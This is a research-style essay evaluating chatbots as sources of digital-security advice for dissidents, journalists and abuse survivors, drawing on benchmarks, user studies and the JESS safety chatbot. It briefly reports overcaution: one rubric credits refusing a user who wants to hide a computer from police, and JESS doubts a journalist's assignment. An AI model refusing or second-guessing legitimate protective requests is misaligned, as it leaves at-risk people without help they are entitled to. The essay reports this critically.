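An answer that only confirms that governments can find and block bridges gets 11 of the 21 points, three for the correct statement and eight for avoiding the two errors.

Both errors listed in this rubric underestimate the protection a bridge gives. Overestimating it is more dangerous for a dissident, but a chatbot that explained how bridges disguise traffic and then claimed that no government can find them would still earn at least 13 of the 21 points. Six further items, the same for every question, cover how the answer is delivered. One of them deducts two points for overstating how well something works, a small penalty for an error that could lead to an arrest.

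The 18 models produced too many answers for the researchers to mark by hand, so they had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, apply the rubrics. They compared its marks with the experts' marks for one answer to each question. The correlation was 0.85 overall, where 1 would be perfect, with 0.96 for the factual items and 0.78 for delivery, where the experts themselves may have been inconsistent. These figures may slightly overstate the agreement, because the team had adjusted the grader's instructions until the agreement stopped improving. Still, the grader seems reliable on facts, which matter most here.

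### What the scores mean

Meiklejohn and colleagues asked each of the 18 models every question five times, which produced 40,500 answers. The average score was 82%. GPT 5.0 scored highest, at 87%. The best models from Anthropic and Google, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, each scored 84%. Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored lowest, at about 67%.

The researchers count a score below 65% as failing, and 14% of answers failed. The paper rounds this to one in ten, but it is closer to one in seven. The failure rate varied widely by model, from 7% for GPT 5.0 (156 of 2,250 answers) to 36% for Qwen 3 (800 of 2,250).

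These numbers don't measure how many answers were harmful, because an answer can also lose points for being long or badly organised. Qwen 3 did about as well on the factual items as DeepSeek 3.2, which scored 80% overall. Qwen 3's overall score was low mainly because it had 86% of the listed delivery faults, such as giving more information or more tasks than the question needed. A frightened user may well give up on an answer like that, but that is a different problem from false advice.

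An answer also earns points for every listed error it avoids. On one question that the paper works through, a blank page would earn 18 of 43 points, or 42%, so an average of 82% makes the answers look closer to perfect than they are.

Models did best on scams, with an average of 88%, and worst on reporting or removing content, with 77%. Privacy tools, which activists need more than most people do, had the second-lowest average, 79%. This category includes Tor, VPNs, encryption and deleting data.

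The researchers found little improvement between versions of the same model. Most scores changed by between −3 and +2 percentage points, but Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 16 points higher than Qwen 3. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released more capable models, which may score higher. The questions, rubrics and grader are public, so anyone can test these newer models, but the questions are more likely to be in a newer model's training data.

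### The worst answers

Some of the most serious failures were in answers about domestic abuse. When a person asked how to remove spyware, most models gave technical instructions without mentioning that an abuser who suddenly loses access may become violent. When another person asked how to hide their location from an abuser, one model suggested going to a shop in disguise, because "abusers rarely go to stores midday." In response to a question about stalking, models dismissed possible location tracking as mere intimidation.

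An activist with spyware on her phone could similarly make a mistake by following technically correct removal instructions immediately. If the police are watching her through the phone, removing the spyware would alert them that she knows. It may also destroy evidence that Access Now's investigators could have used.

Another failure matters to anyone who expects a police search. A person who worked with very sensitive data said they destroyed files by moving them into an encrypted Cryptomator vault, locking it, removing its password from their password manager, and shredding the vault with a second program. They asked whether this was necessary, or whether deleting a file inside the vault was enough.

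The method's first step is flawed because moving a file into the vault leaves the original, unencrypted data on the disk, where recovery software may find it. Shredding the file then destroys only the encrypted copy. The models' answers to this question averaged 53%, and many praised the vault without mentioning this problem.

One such answer, which the paper includes in full, called the method "thorough" and reasonable for legal, medical and financial data. It also correctly warned that shredding is less reliable on solid-state drives, a point that EFF recently moved to the top of its own guide. But it never mentioned the originals. It earned 24 of 43 points, or 56%.

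An answer can make the same mistake and still pass. It would lose five points for the false reassurance, five for not saying that the method isn't fully effective, and five for not explaining why. If it met every other item in the rubric, it would get 28 of 43 points, just over 65%. The passing grade therefore doesn't reliably separate safe answers from dangerous ones.

*Digital Security Under Compound Threats* (2026), a study of North Korean defectors in China, recommends that security advice state what a practice protects against and what it leaves exposed. In a closely related example, it says that clearing records from a phone may leave copies on other devices, in backups or in the logs of a service or network. This is a good standard for any source of advice to people under surveillance, and the vault answers did not meet it.

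Other bad answers were more wasteful than dangerous. One model told a person who suspected malware that getting rid of the device was the safest option. Another advised someone who wanted more privacy in their payment apps to open an account at a different bank. People with little money can't follow advice like this, and they may conclude that security isn't for them.

### Ten answers to the same question

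In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University searched WildChat, a public collection of 3.2 million real chatbot conversations, and found 14,727 English prompts about security and privacy. Some asked for code, exam answers or help with an attack. From the prompts that asked for advice, the researchers chose 270, 30 in each of nine categories.

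The researchers gave each prompt to each of five models ten times. GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 are commercial models and had web search available. Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout are open-weight models, which the researchers ran on their own hardware. Three commercial models then scored every answer from 1 to 10, using a checklist for each prompt. Models had drafted the checklists, and two researchers had reviewed and merged them. A score of 7 or 8 means "good but improvable".

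To measure consistency, the researchers used another model to judge whether the passages relevant to the checklist in two answers to the same prompt supported each other. Each prompt had ten answers, which made 45 pairs. The researchers called a prompt's answers consistent if the average result was above 0.5.

| Model | Average score | Prompts averaging 7 or more | Prompts with consistent answers |
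|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 8.67 | 98% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.52 | 94% | 94.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.47 | 91% | 92.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 7.90 | 77% | 89.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.71 | 47% | 97.4% |

The 98% for GPT 5.5 is the share of prompts whose ten answers averaged at least 7, not the share of answers that were good. Nine strong answers and one bad one can still average at least 7, and a user, who normally sees only one answer, may get the bad one.

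The order of the top three is also uncertain, because those three models did the marking, including of their own answers. GPT 5.5 and Gemini each gave its own answers the highest average score. The researchers averaged the three sets of scores to reduce this bias. All three markers scored Llama 4 well below the others, so that result is much more reliable.

Llama 4 gave the most consistent answers but also the worst. Consistency is therefore not a sign of accuracy, and someone who checks an answer by asking Llama 4 the same question again may get the same mistake. Its answers included the false claim that Google Workspace could automatically delete inactive users' accounts. It also confused "dox", which means to publish someone's private information, with the antibiotic doxycycline.

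Contradictions between good answers can be harmless. Claude gave two answers when a user asked whether HTTPS makes a site safe. One listed two guarantees, encryption and a check on who controls the domain, while the other said encryption was the only one. But both told the user that a site with HTTPS can still be a scam, which is what the user needed to know. However, when Gemini gave two answers about default file permissions on Linux, an operating system, both listed the same defaults but only one recommended stricter settings for private data. On a shared computer, that omission could let another user read an activist's files.

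Open-weight models matter to some at-risk users because a person can run one on her own machine without sending her questions to a company. The Carnegie Mellon results suggest that she may get worse advice in exchange for this privacy. How much worse depends on the model, since DeepSeek 3.2, also open-weight, came within four points of Claude Opus 4.6 in HelpBench. Hardware is a bigger obstacle. Kim and colleagues ran their two open-weight models on four Nvidia H100 processors, which are made for data centres. A model small enough for an ordinary laptop would probably do worse than a large one of the same generation.

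Some of the checklists are also poorly suited to activists. One user wanted to hide a small computer holding passwords and cryptocurrency wallets in case the police raided their house. Responses earned credit for refusing to help hide the computer, as well as for recommending strong encryption, so a high score on prompts like this partly measures whether the model refused. A refusal may be right if the user is a criminal, but a journalist protecting her sources could ask nearly the same question.

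The two studies' results differ less than their main figures, 82% and 98%, suggest, because the figures measure different things. The 82% is the average share of points earned by 18 models, with points deducted for wordiness. The 98% is the share of prompts on which the best of five newer models had a "good" average score. HelpBench is the better guide to mistakes because experts decided what a correct answer was. The Carnegie Mellon study covers more recent models and shows how much one model's answers vary.

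### When the user is in danger

Average scores can hide worse results for the people who could be harmed most. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) reports a consistent safety gap for highly vulnerable users across the models and subjects it tested. The closest evidence in digital security concerns people whose partners use technology to control or spy on them.

*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and two specialised chatbots for abuse survivors, Ruth and Aimee. Experts marked 268 answers and found fault with 86% of them. The share they considered unsafe ranged from 54% for GPT-4o to 74% for Aimee. The specialised chatbots did no better than the general-purpose ones, even though an American domestic violence hotline recommends Ruth.

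These results are much worse than HelpBench's, partly because the models are older and partly because the standard is stricter. An answer could count as unsafe for leaving out a warning, for example that changing a password might provoke the abuser. Many answers would have been acceptable for someone worried about a stranger. For instance, all four chatbots recommended encrypted messengers such as Signal, which give little protection from a partner who can open the phone. In 21 cases, chatbots suggested VPNs against spyware, account hijacking or harassment, none of which a VPN stops.

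The researchers also asked 114 survivors how difficult the advice would be to follow and how confident they would be in following it. The survivors rated the answers that experts had considered perfect no differently from the flawed ones. Only 22 answers were perfect, so the study could have missed a modest difference. But if users can't tell good advice from bad, they won't know which answers to ignore.

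An abuse survivor's partner may know the passcode and sleep in the same room, while a state targeting a dissident can get data from phone companies and pay for mercenary spyware. Either adversary may notice a change the person makes and react to it. Advice for the general public rarely has to take this into account.

### What the studies leave open

HelpBench and the Carnegie Mellon study both used only English and graded single answers to single messages. In a real conversation, a user can correct a misunderstanding or add something important she left out, but she can also mislead the chatbot further. Meiklejohn and colleagues selected posts with enough context for a full answer, so their questions are probably clearer than many that chatbots receive.

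Few of the questions are likely to come from dissidents. Reddit's users are mostly young and American, and WildChat's users reached its chatbot through a website popular with people interested in AI. The Tor question could have come from an activist, but most of the questions concern consumer problems such as banned accounts and suspicious emails. A model's average performance on these questions may be a poor guide to how well it handles a question about an informer in a protest group.

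Neither study compared people who used a chatbot with people who read a guide, so neither can show how much a chatbot's answers add. Even a flawed chatbot may be an improvement for people who would otherwise ask on Reddit, a common alternative. Meiklejohn and colleagues rarely used advice from Reddit in their rubrics because they considered its usefulness and accuracy limited.

Researchers could test part of this with little effort by using the same rubrics to mark the best-rated Reddit reply to each question and the most relevant page of Surveillance Self-Defense. The guide would probably lose points where it doesn't address the question, but do better than chatbots where they invent details. The scores would be comparable across sources, but they wouldn't show what people do with the advice.

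### A trial with people

A medical study shows why that difference matters. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what they would do. The researchers randomly assigned some to use one of three chatbots and the rest to use whatever they normally would, mostly a web search or their own knowledge.

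Given the full descriptions, the models named a relevant medical condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, significantly less often than the control group, and were no better than the control group at choosing what to do. In a sample of 30 conversations, more than half of the users' first messages left out necessary information. The models also mentioned correct conditions that users then left out of their answers. The models' scores on medical exam questions did not predict any of these results.

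The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Security advice may also be easier to act on than a diagnosis. But a score of 82% or 98% for the answers doesn't show that the same share of users end up safer.

The digital-security experiment described earlier, which would compare a chatbot, a guide and people's usual sources, could use parts of this design. Researchers would recruit activists and journalists through organisations they already trust, in several countries and languages. A fourth group could have both the chatbot and the guide, since many people would use both.

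Each participant would get a spare phone and laptop containing invented messages and contacts, so a mistake would expose nobody. They would do realistic tasks: preparing for a march, responding to a spyware warning, or destroying a file before a search. Afterwards the researchers would inspect the devices and try to recover the file. They would also ask participants what they believed was now safe, because a person who wrongly believes a file is gone may take risks she would otherwise avoid.

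*I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025) is a precedent for part of this. Participants changed security settings on a Windows machine while a chatbot gave them good or deliberately bad advice. The study was about trust and did not compare chatbots with guides, but it recorded what people did as well as what they said.

The trial would have to be large. Suppose half of the guide group complete a task correctly and 60% of the chatbot group do. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 390 people in each group. Serious mistakes are rarer, so a trial of that size could easily miss a doubling in their rate. If 2% of one group and 4% of the other wiped a phone that held evidence, the researchers would need about 1,140 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting the difference.

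## Tailored advice and what the user must disclose

The right security advice depends partly on who is asking. Tailoring advice to one person requires knowing at least five things: who might attack her, which devices and apps she uses, what the law lets the police do, who else is involved, and what she has already done.

Suppose a reporter is about to fly home to a country where border police question journalists and sometimes take their phones. She has been talking to a confidential source through an encrypted messenger, and she asks whether to delete the chats before she leaves. The short answer is probably yes. The table uses invented details to show what that answer leaves out.

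| Fact | The reporter's case | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Border police who can hold the phone for hours | Encryption between two phones does not help once somebody has one of them unlocked |
| Devices and apps | Her laptop is logged in to the same messenger, and her phone makes cloud backups | Copies may survive in both places |
| Legal exposure | Police can demand a passcode, and wiping a phone may count as destroying evidence | She may need a lawyer's answer before a technical one |
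| Companions | The source has the same chats | Deleting one copy protects neither of them if police find the other |
| Steps already taken | She turned on disappearing messages yesterday | The setting may not apply to older messages |

The source's phone matters as much as the reporter's. Al-Maskati, the director of Access Now's helpline, told Kriesel that many journalists don't encrypt their conversations with sources at all, so if either person is arrested, both are exposed.

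### One question, three kinds of help

EFF's *Your Security Plan* gives readers six questions: what they want to protect, from whom, how bad the consequences of failure would be, how likely the danger is, how much trouble they will go to, and who their allies are. These suit the reporter's problem well, since the question about allies should make her think of the source, and the one about trouble should make her ask whether she could travel with a different phone.

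But she has to answer the questions alone. EFF tells readers to list their data, where they keep it and who has access to it. If she leaves her laptop off the list, nobody points it out. The plan also can't include her country's rules on passcodes. When she has finished it, she still has to choose the right tool guides and combine them.

A chatbot can respond to what a user tells it. If she mentions her laptop, it can explain that her messaging app may keep a separate copy of her messages there. It can also look up the law, and she can ask again if she doesn't understand a step. But if she types only her original question, the chatbot can't tailor its answer unless it asks her for more details. People often don't know which facts matter. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, more than half of a sample of first messages left out information the chatbot needed.

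A chatbot also has to rely on what the user tells it. She may say she deleted the chats when she only archived them, and a chatbot in a browser cannot check her device or call the source. An answer can be correct about deletion but omit the danger that deleting creates, as many HelpBench answers did when the person asking was at risk from someone close by.

A human adviser would probably ask about the background first. EFF staff begin their training sessions by learning about the group's work and the threats its peers have faced, according to an account EFF published in June 2026. For the reporter, this would mean finding out what happened to colleagues who recently flew into the same airport. That information may not be written down anywhere, in which case the reporter won't find it in a guide or through a web search.

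The staff then take the group through a threat-modelling exercise, which is sometimes enough for people to continue on their own. With the group's consent, they may also search public records, data brokers (companies that sell personal information) and databases of leaked passwords for information a stranger could find about the group. They check which trackers the group's website uses, because these put its visitors at risk too. They start training people only after this, and the topics depend on the group's threats. Examples include encrypted backups and avoiding surveillance at a protest.

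EFF has found it easiest to begin with non-technical recommendations, such as making someone responsible for backups or agreeing on code words. The reporter might arrange for a colleague to call a lawyer if she hasn't sent a message within three hours of landing. If the police detain her, that helps her more than a better messaging app. But she asked about deleting chats, and someone answering only that question would not have suggested it.

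Human advisers may know less than a chatbot about an unusual phone, and they may not be free before the flight. Al-Maskati's preventive work takes six or seven months, which is too long for someone leaving next week, although his helpline handles urgent cases much faster.

EFF also writes that its sessions often amount to presenting material from Surveillance Self-Defense, with staff helping people apply it to their own context. A chatbot could most plausibly take over this part of the work, because it has been trained on much the same kind of material and the participants already know their context. Staff who know what happened to other groups, or who notice when a participant has stopped following, would be harder to replace.

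### What human tailoring achieves

Al-Maskati told Kriesel that his helpline's staff don't give general advice, just as hospital doctors don't prescribe medicine without a scan or a blood test.

When Kriesel asked what anyone could do, however, he recommended restarting a phone at least twice a day. Some government spyware stays only in a phone's temporary memory, so a restart removes it and the attacker has to infect the phone again. A chatbot can give this advice without interviewing the user. A fair amount of security advice is similarly general, which limits the benefit of tailoring. Tailoring helps most when a standard precaution could backfire, or when a person can manage only one precaution out of ten.

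Good tailoring may depend on the adviser's own experience. *Searching for a Farang* (2025) describes technology classes at a centre in Pattaya, Thailand, for women who look for relationships with foreign men (*farang* means a Westerner). Most of the teachers had similar histories. They had done sex work, married a foreigner and moved abroad with him, or faced scams, threats and abuse. They taught the women what they had come to learn, which was how to handle online conversations with such men. A course on strong passwords and secure messengers would have been accurate but probably less useful to them.

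People in more danger are not always more motivated to protect themselves. *The Motivated Can Encrypt (Even with PGP)* (2021) looked at how people with real privacy threats responded over the long term to training in PGP, a method of encrypting email that two decades of research have found hard to use. To the researchers' disappointment, people at greater risk tended to respond less well. They suggest finding out what brought each person to the training and building on that, for example by showing people in high-risk activism what they personally stand to gain. A chatbot could ask about motivation, as a trainer can, but someone who has lost interest has probably stopped using it.

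It is hard to say how much safer any of this makes people. Internews (2024), a non-profit that supports independent media, wrote a framework for evaluating digital security training because it found the field had no coherent way to assess effectiveness. Evaluators often have to judge whole programmes. The *Evaluation Report* from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs presents the external evaluation of Front Line Defenders for 2022 to 2025, which covers a programme on killings, gender-related threats and business-related threats as well as digital ones. The programme's results would not necessarily reflect its digital advice.

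Two other evaluations support tailoring in general terms. Digital Defenders Partnership, which helps human rights defenders facing digital threats, commissioned one in 2022. Its *DDP’s 2020-2023 external mid-term evaluation* reports that one of the organisation's strengths was its regional teams, which understood local context and culture better and could customise their support. In Open Briefing's *Our impact*, the evaluators conclude that the organisation's main long-term effect was to restore "agency, continuity, and confidence", not to eliminate risk.

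Confidence matters to someone who would otherwise give up her work, but it is weak evidence of safety. The abuse survivors in Prakash and colleagues' study were no more confident about perfect answers than about flawed ones. Support for human tailoring comes more from reasons to expect it to work than from measured results, so nobody yet knows how far a chatbot falls short of it.

### When the user does not control the phone

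Some people can't follow standard advice even when they understand it. *Digital Security Under Compound Threats* draws on interviews with 19 North Koreans living in northeast China without legal status. If the Chinese authorities find them, they face detention and forced return to North Korea. North Korean agents also pressure their relatives at home and spread spyware among defectors, some of it disguised as recipe or health apps.

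China requires people to register phone numbers under their real identity, and the main messaging and payment services also require identity documents. The defectors have none they can safely show, so most used phones and SIM cards that an employer or a broker had bought and registered. Some employers inspected or confiscated the phones. One participant lived in an employer's home and didn't dare ask what the employer had seen when he looked through the phone.

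Much ordinary advice fails here. Getting a new number requires an identity document or another broker. Changing a password may achieve little if the employer controls the number used to recover the account. A secure messenger may be the wrong choice on a phone that the employer inspects, because he may ask what it is for. The researchers didn't ask participants to install unfamiliar security tools for the interviews, because the tools could have aroused suspicion or left new traces. They held three interviews in person and the rest by telephone or on Tencent Meeting, a Chinese video-call service that collects data about devices and meeting times.

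The participants had worked out many precautions of their own, but they often overestimated how well these protected them. Fourteen turned off Wi-Fi to avoid being located and cleared chats from their phones. But a phone network can locate a phone without Wi-Fi, and the messaging company may keep its own copies of the chats. Eleven changed accounts from time to time but added their old contacts back on the same phone, which makes it easy to link the accounts. Some borrowed a phone for sensitive calls, but the phone company still had a record of the call and the phone's owner also knew about it.

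A chatbot or a good guide in Korean could correct all of these beliefs. One participant could hardly believe it when the interviewer asked about copies on Tencent's servers. Only two of the 19 had replaced a fear of everything digital with more precise precautions, after training from a non-profit or information from a variety of sources. Six had relaxed mainly because nothing bad had happened to them yet. These numbers are small and based on people's own recollections, but they suggest room for better explanations.

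However, explanations don't give anyone control of the phone. To be useful, a chatbot would have to ask who registered the SIM card and who else can unlock the phone, then recommend only steps the person could take without provoking the employer. It would also have to account for the possibility that the employer might read the conversation. The researchers point out that seeking help may require these people to disclose the facts they are trying to hide.

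Others had given up smartphones altogether. One participant learned during the interview that a group in the same city had been helping defectors for years. This person's phone could only make calls, so neither a chatbot nor a website could reach them.

The researchers recruited through trusted contacts and did not inspect any phones, so the study can't show how common these problems are or confirm who was watching whom. They deliberately chose an extreme case, but an employee whose company manages her laptop and a student whose parents pay for his phone face milder forms of the same difficulty. Advice for them should start with the question of who controls the device. A tailored answer can do that, while a general guide may mention the question only in passing.

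### JESS, a specialised chatbot for journalists

JESS (Journalist Expert Safety Support) is an attempt to automate part of a safety adviser's job. According to CJR's *Your Job Is (More) Safe with JESS* (2026), Gina Chua, an editor at the news organisation Semafor, and Mike Christie, who had overseen reporters' safety at Reuters, came up with the idea in the spring of 2024. They wanted to help newsrooms that could not afford a trainer like Christie. When CJR asked about publishing the same advice as a big book, Chua said nobody would read it.

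That September, the ACOS Alliance (2024), a coalition of news organisations and press-freedom groups, announced that it would develop the tool with the Journalism Protection Initiative at the City University of New York (CUNY). An early prototype already existed, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation provided $550,000. The ACOS Alliance (2025) planned to launch JESS in autumn 2025, but it opened on 21 May 2026.

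JESS answers from documents that its makers chose. Christie wrote most of them, and others draw on guides from the Freedom of the Press Foundation, Reporters Without Borders and the International News Safety Institute. As Chua explains in *Safety First* (2026), JESS uses retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches the documents for passages relevant to the question, then passes them to a language model, which writes an answer from them. JESS links to the sources so that a journalist can check them.

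This should make JESS less likely to make things up, though Nikita Roy, whose consultancy built the system, told CJR that it still can. It also means that JESS depends on its library. Martin Shelton of the Freedom of the Press Foundation, one of the testers, found that some key digital security material was out of date when he first tried JESS. The team has since updated the material, and Shelton expects it to need regular updates. A chatbot built on guides can give outdated advice if the guides aren't maintained, and its users may not notice because the wording of each answer is new.

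Newmark J-School's *New AI Safety Tool expands critical safety guidance for journalists and editors* (2026) describes two features. One answers single questions about subjects such as protests, harassment and extreme weather. The other, still in beta, takes a journalist through a structured risk assessment and produces a safety plan that she can edit and save. Chua compares this second feature to a conversation with a security adviser. It may be more valuable than the first, because the journalist doesn't have to know in advance which facts matter.

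Kate Parkinson, a safety specialist, wrote the early templates for the plans and spent at least 100 hours testing JESS. She posed as other people, such as a Black woman covering a march in a neighbourhood where a nationalist group had published her private details. JESS takes account of the race, gender, age and immigration status a user gives it because, Parkinson says, the same hazard is more dangerous for some people than for others.

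More than a dozen journalists also tested JESS. One told CJR that it could be helpful, but that the amount of information was sometimes overwhelming or off the mark. The team has since changed it, although the answers can still be long. Kate Ortega, operations manager at Business Insider, enjoyed using it and would consider it as a supplement to her own safety advice, but said so many different and serious things can go wrong that "you need a brain". Shelton also thought it was helpful, and said some situations would still call for a person.

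CJR's writer asked JESS to plan for a protest in a conservative part of the United States. It gave suggestions ranked by priority, including head and eye protection. It also noted that the danger depended on how her identity, her outlet's branding, the crowd, the counterprotesters and the police would interact at that event. This is a good list of things to find out, but she would still have had to get the answers herself. JESS also appeared to doubt that the assignment was real, and later acknowledged that it shouldn't have questioned her.

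These are the impressions of a few people, mostly in the trade, about a tool that covers hurricanes as well as hacked accounts, so they don't establish how often its digital security advice is right. A curated library doesn't guarantee good advice, since the two specialised chatbots for abuse survivors did no better than general-purpose ones in Prakash and colleagues' test. JESS is also limited to reporting within the United States, so it would not have covered the reporter flying home. A global version is due later in 2026.

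The plans for JESS's underlying model changed. In 2025 Roy told the Reuters Institute that JESS would avoid OpenAI's and Google's models because journalists worried about their data. It would use open-weight models on CUNY's own servers, and only approved users would get access. But by May 2026, according to CJR, Roy said that JESS ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Chua's post from the same month still lists avoiding a commercial model for privacy reasons as one of the complications of the work. Neither source explains the change. Wanting a stronger model would be an understandable reason, but it would mean that JESS's makers had to choose between giving worried journalists better answers and keeping their questions from an outside company.

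### What the company learns

Parkinson's test question contains the user's race, gender, assignment and adversary in a single sentence. A reader of a guide would find the relevant page without telling anyone these things, though the publisher's server may record the visit.

EFF advises readers of *Your Security Plan* that in some circumstances they may want to destroy their list of adversaries after writing it. A person who does the same exercise with a chatbot has given that list to a company, often along with the weaknesses in her defences. If police obtain the conversation, they learn what she is afraid of, which of her devices are unprotected and whose names she wants to keep from them.

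Services differ in how long they keep conversations. Roy told CJR that chats with JESS are private and never used to train models. By default, they stay in the user's browser for 24 hours and JESS doesn't store them on its servers, although users can choose to save their history there. Journalists can also use JESS's material through their own Claude or ChatGPT accounts. The rules of those services then apply, and Chua acknowledges that this is less private than using JESS itself.

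Keeping a conversation in the browser for even 24 hours can be too long if somebody takes the laptop. Shelton wrote about such seizures in Freedom of the Press Foundation's *What if your chatbot was end-to-end encrypted?*, after the FBI had raided a Washington Post journalist's home and taken her phone and two laptops. He recommends encrypting the disk, but this protects a computer only when it is off or has not been unlocked since it was turned on. Closing the lid overnight instead of shutting the laptop down leaves the day's conversation much easier to read.

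The model also has to receive a question in order to answer it, so JESS's storage rules cover only part of how the question is handled. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible businesses that build products on its models that it will not keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing them. Automated safety systems still examine each exchange. CJR's article doesn't mention whether JESS has this arrangement. The offer is for customers of OpenAI's programming interface, so a dissident who opens ChatGPT in a browser can't assume that it covers her.

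A court can also override a company's deletion rules. In May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had deleted themselves, as possible evidence in the New York Times's copyright suit. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' side 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld that order in January 2026. The preservation order did not cover conversations under zero data retention, because OpenAI does not store them.

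The publishers wanted evidence about copyright and had no interest in any particular user, but police may be looking for one person. The more closely a chatbot's advice fits a journalist's situation, the more she has had to tell it about herself. Removing her name may not help much, because the airport, the date of the flight and the subject of her reporting could be enough to identify her.

The company's location also matters. A dissident in a country with little influence over American courts may be safer from her own government with an American chatbot than with a domestic one. An American activist whose adversary is the FBI may be safer with a foreign one. The right tool therefore depends on the user's threat model, which she has to work out before she can safely ask a chatbot for help with it.

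### Access Now's refusal to use AI on cases

Access Now's helpline doesn't put case material into AI tools. Al-Maskati told Kriesel that the organisation had recently written an internal policy that separates public information from private. Staff may ask an AI tool to summarise an article already online, but he rules out using one to summarise or translate a message from someone who wrote to the helpline. When staff can't read the language of a message, they instead ask whether the person knows another one or refer the case to a regional group.

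His main argument is about trust. People tell the helpline things that could get them arrested, and he doubts they would continue if they knew staff were running their cases through AI. Before using any tool, staff also ask what it collects from people's devices, how it stores the data and for how long, how it uses AI, who developed it and where it is based. If they can't get answers, they choose something less advanced that protects the information.

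Kriesel's claim in the interview that bringing in AI immediately compromises security is too broad. A model running on the helpline's own computers would not send anything to an outside company, though it would give a small team one more system to secure. Al-Maskati's argument about trust is stronger because it holds even if nothing leaks.

His rule covers what staff may do with other people's secrets. Someone who types her own situation into a chatbot risks information that is only partly hers. Tailoring works best when she includes her companions, but they haven't agreed to be included. The reporter's source trusted her with a name, and perhaps a job and a phone number. She can ask about the chats without disclosing any of these.

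### Chatbots that reveal less

Some chatbots are designed to prevent the company that runs them from reading users' conversations. Moxie Marlinspike, who founded Signal, has started one called Confer. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, Confer encrypts conversations with a key that the user's device creates and stores. Users log in with a passkey, a credential tied to their device that reliably protects against phishing.

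The model runs on a server and has to process readable text, so encryption can't work here exactly as it does between two friends. The user depends on the server's software not passing that text to anyone. Confer's code is public, and people with enough skill can check that the server is running it, but most users will have to rely on someone else to check.

Confer's free version uses a limited model that may decline some questions, such as those that would be censored in China, which is a problem for a Chinese dissident. Subscribers can choose other models. The foundation also suggests programs such as LM Studio and GPT4All, which run open-weight models on the user's own computer. The computer may keep a record of the questions, so these programs suit someone who fears that a company will face a demand for their data better than someone who expects a raid.

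### The alternatives leave records too

These concerns count less heavily against chatbots because other ways of getting help also expose information. A search engine receives queries such as "delete messages before border search", which are revealing in themselves. The requests for help that Thomas and colleagues collected were on a public website. A phone repairer may see everything on the phone.

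People can reveal more by writing to a helpline than by talking to a chatbot. Access Now vets people who contact it for the first time, partly because some want to trick it into giving them access to other people's accounts. They therefore have to show who they are and what work they do, as well as describe the problem. A chatbot will answer anyone who gives no name, including a border officer.

The risk of disclosure, like the benefit of the advice, should be measured against what the user would have done without the chatbot. If the reporter would have posted her question on Reddit, a private conversation with a chatbot probably exposes less. If she would have typed ten searches, the chatbot company learns more than the search engine would have, because she has connected the facts and explained why they matter. If she would have read a guide already saved on her laptop, almost everything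 she tells the chatbot is information she would otherwise have kept to herself.

The helpline and the chatbot also differ in who holds the user's information. Access Now exists to protect the people who write to it, and its staff choose their tools with that in mind. A chatbot company has many users and doesn't know which ones are in danger. But a helpline for activists is an obvious target for a hostile state, and a list of the people who have contacted it would be valuable. A question about phone settings is less conspicuous among a large chatbot company's millions of conversations. Which is safer depends on whether the adversary is more likely to break in, make a legal demand or pick up the user's phone.

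People can also get some tailored advice without describing their situation. Instead of describing her trip, the reporter could ask a chatbot which facts would change the advice on deleting chats before a border crossing, and what to do in each case. The answer would be longer, with separate branches for phones that make cloud backups and phones that don't. She could then go through it on paper, as she would with EFF's six questions, and ask a lawyer or a helpline about anything she couldn't settle. But nobody else would see her answers, so if she forgot that her laptop was logged in and chose the wrong branch, the chatbot couldn't correct her.

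## Local languages, local knowledge and refusals

Many at-risk users can't follow security advice in English. To help them, a chatbot has to write in a language they understand, have information about conditions in their country, and answer instead of refusing. It may do one of these well and another badly. For example, it may write good Persian but lack information about which VPNs work in Iran, or it may have that information and decline to give it.

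### Which languages the guides and the helpline cover

EFF offers Surveillance Self-Defense in 14 languages: Amharic, Arabic, Burmese, English, French, Mandarin, Pashto, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Thai, Turkish, Urdu and Vietnamese. The guide isn't available in Persian, although EFF published the first international edition in 2009 after protests in Iran. It also isn't available in Korean, which the North Korean defectors in China would need.

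A digital-security guide can offer a language in its menu while much of the guide is still in English. EFF's Burmese index lists 41 guides, not counting the scenarios for particular readers, and 23 have Burmese titles. Those include the security plan, the protest guide and the advice on getting around censorship. The guides to Signal, WhatsApp and Tor have English titles. A protester in Myanmar can therefore read general advice in Burmese on communicating safely, but she probably needs English to follow the instructions for setting up one of these apps.

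Pashto readers get much less. One version of EFF's Pashto index lists 41 guides, but only six have Pashto titles. Even the protest guide is in English. This version still lists three guides to Tor on desktop computers that EFF merged in 2025, so coverage may have improved since.

Chinese readers are better off than Burmese readers because most of the guides are in Chinese. These include EFF's two 2025 guides to iPhone and Android privacy settings, which still have English titles in the Burmese index. But both indexes list the guides to managing Signal groups and to privacy with AI tools in English, so EFF's advice on whether it is safe to ask a chatbot for help isn't yet available in either language.

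Titles show these delays better than dates do. The English version of EFF's *Attending a Protest* has a review date of 26 June 2026. A Spanish pocket version, EFF's *Protege tu información durante una protesta* (2025), has 2025 in its file name, so Spanish speakers seem to get fairly recent advice. A translation can also match the English text and still be old, because some English pages, such as the security plan, are old. EFF's *Tool Guides* page warns that parts of the guide can go out of date, and translation adds a further delay.

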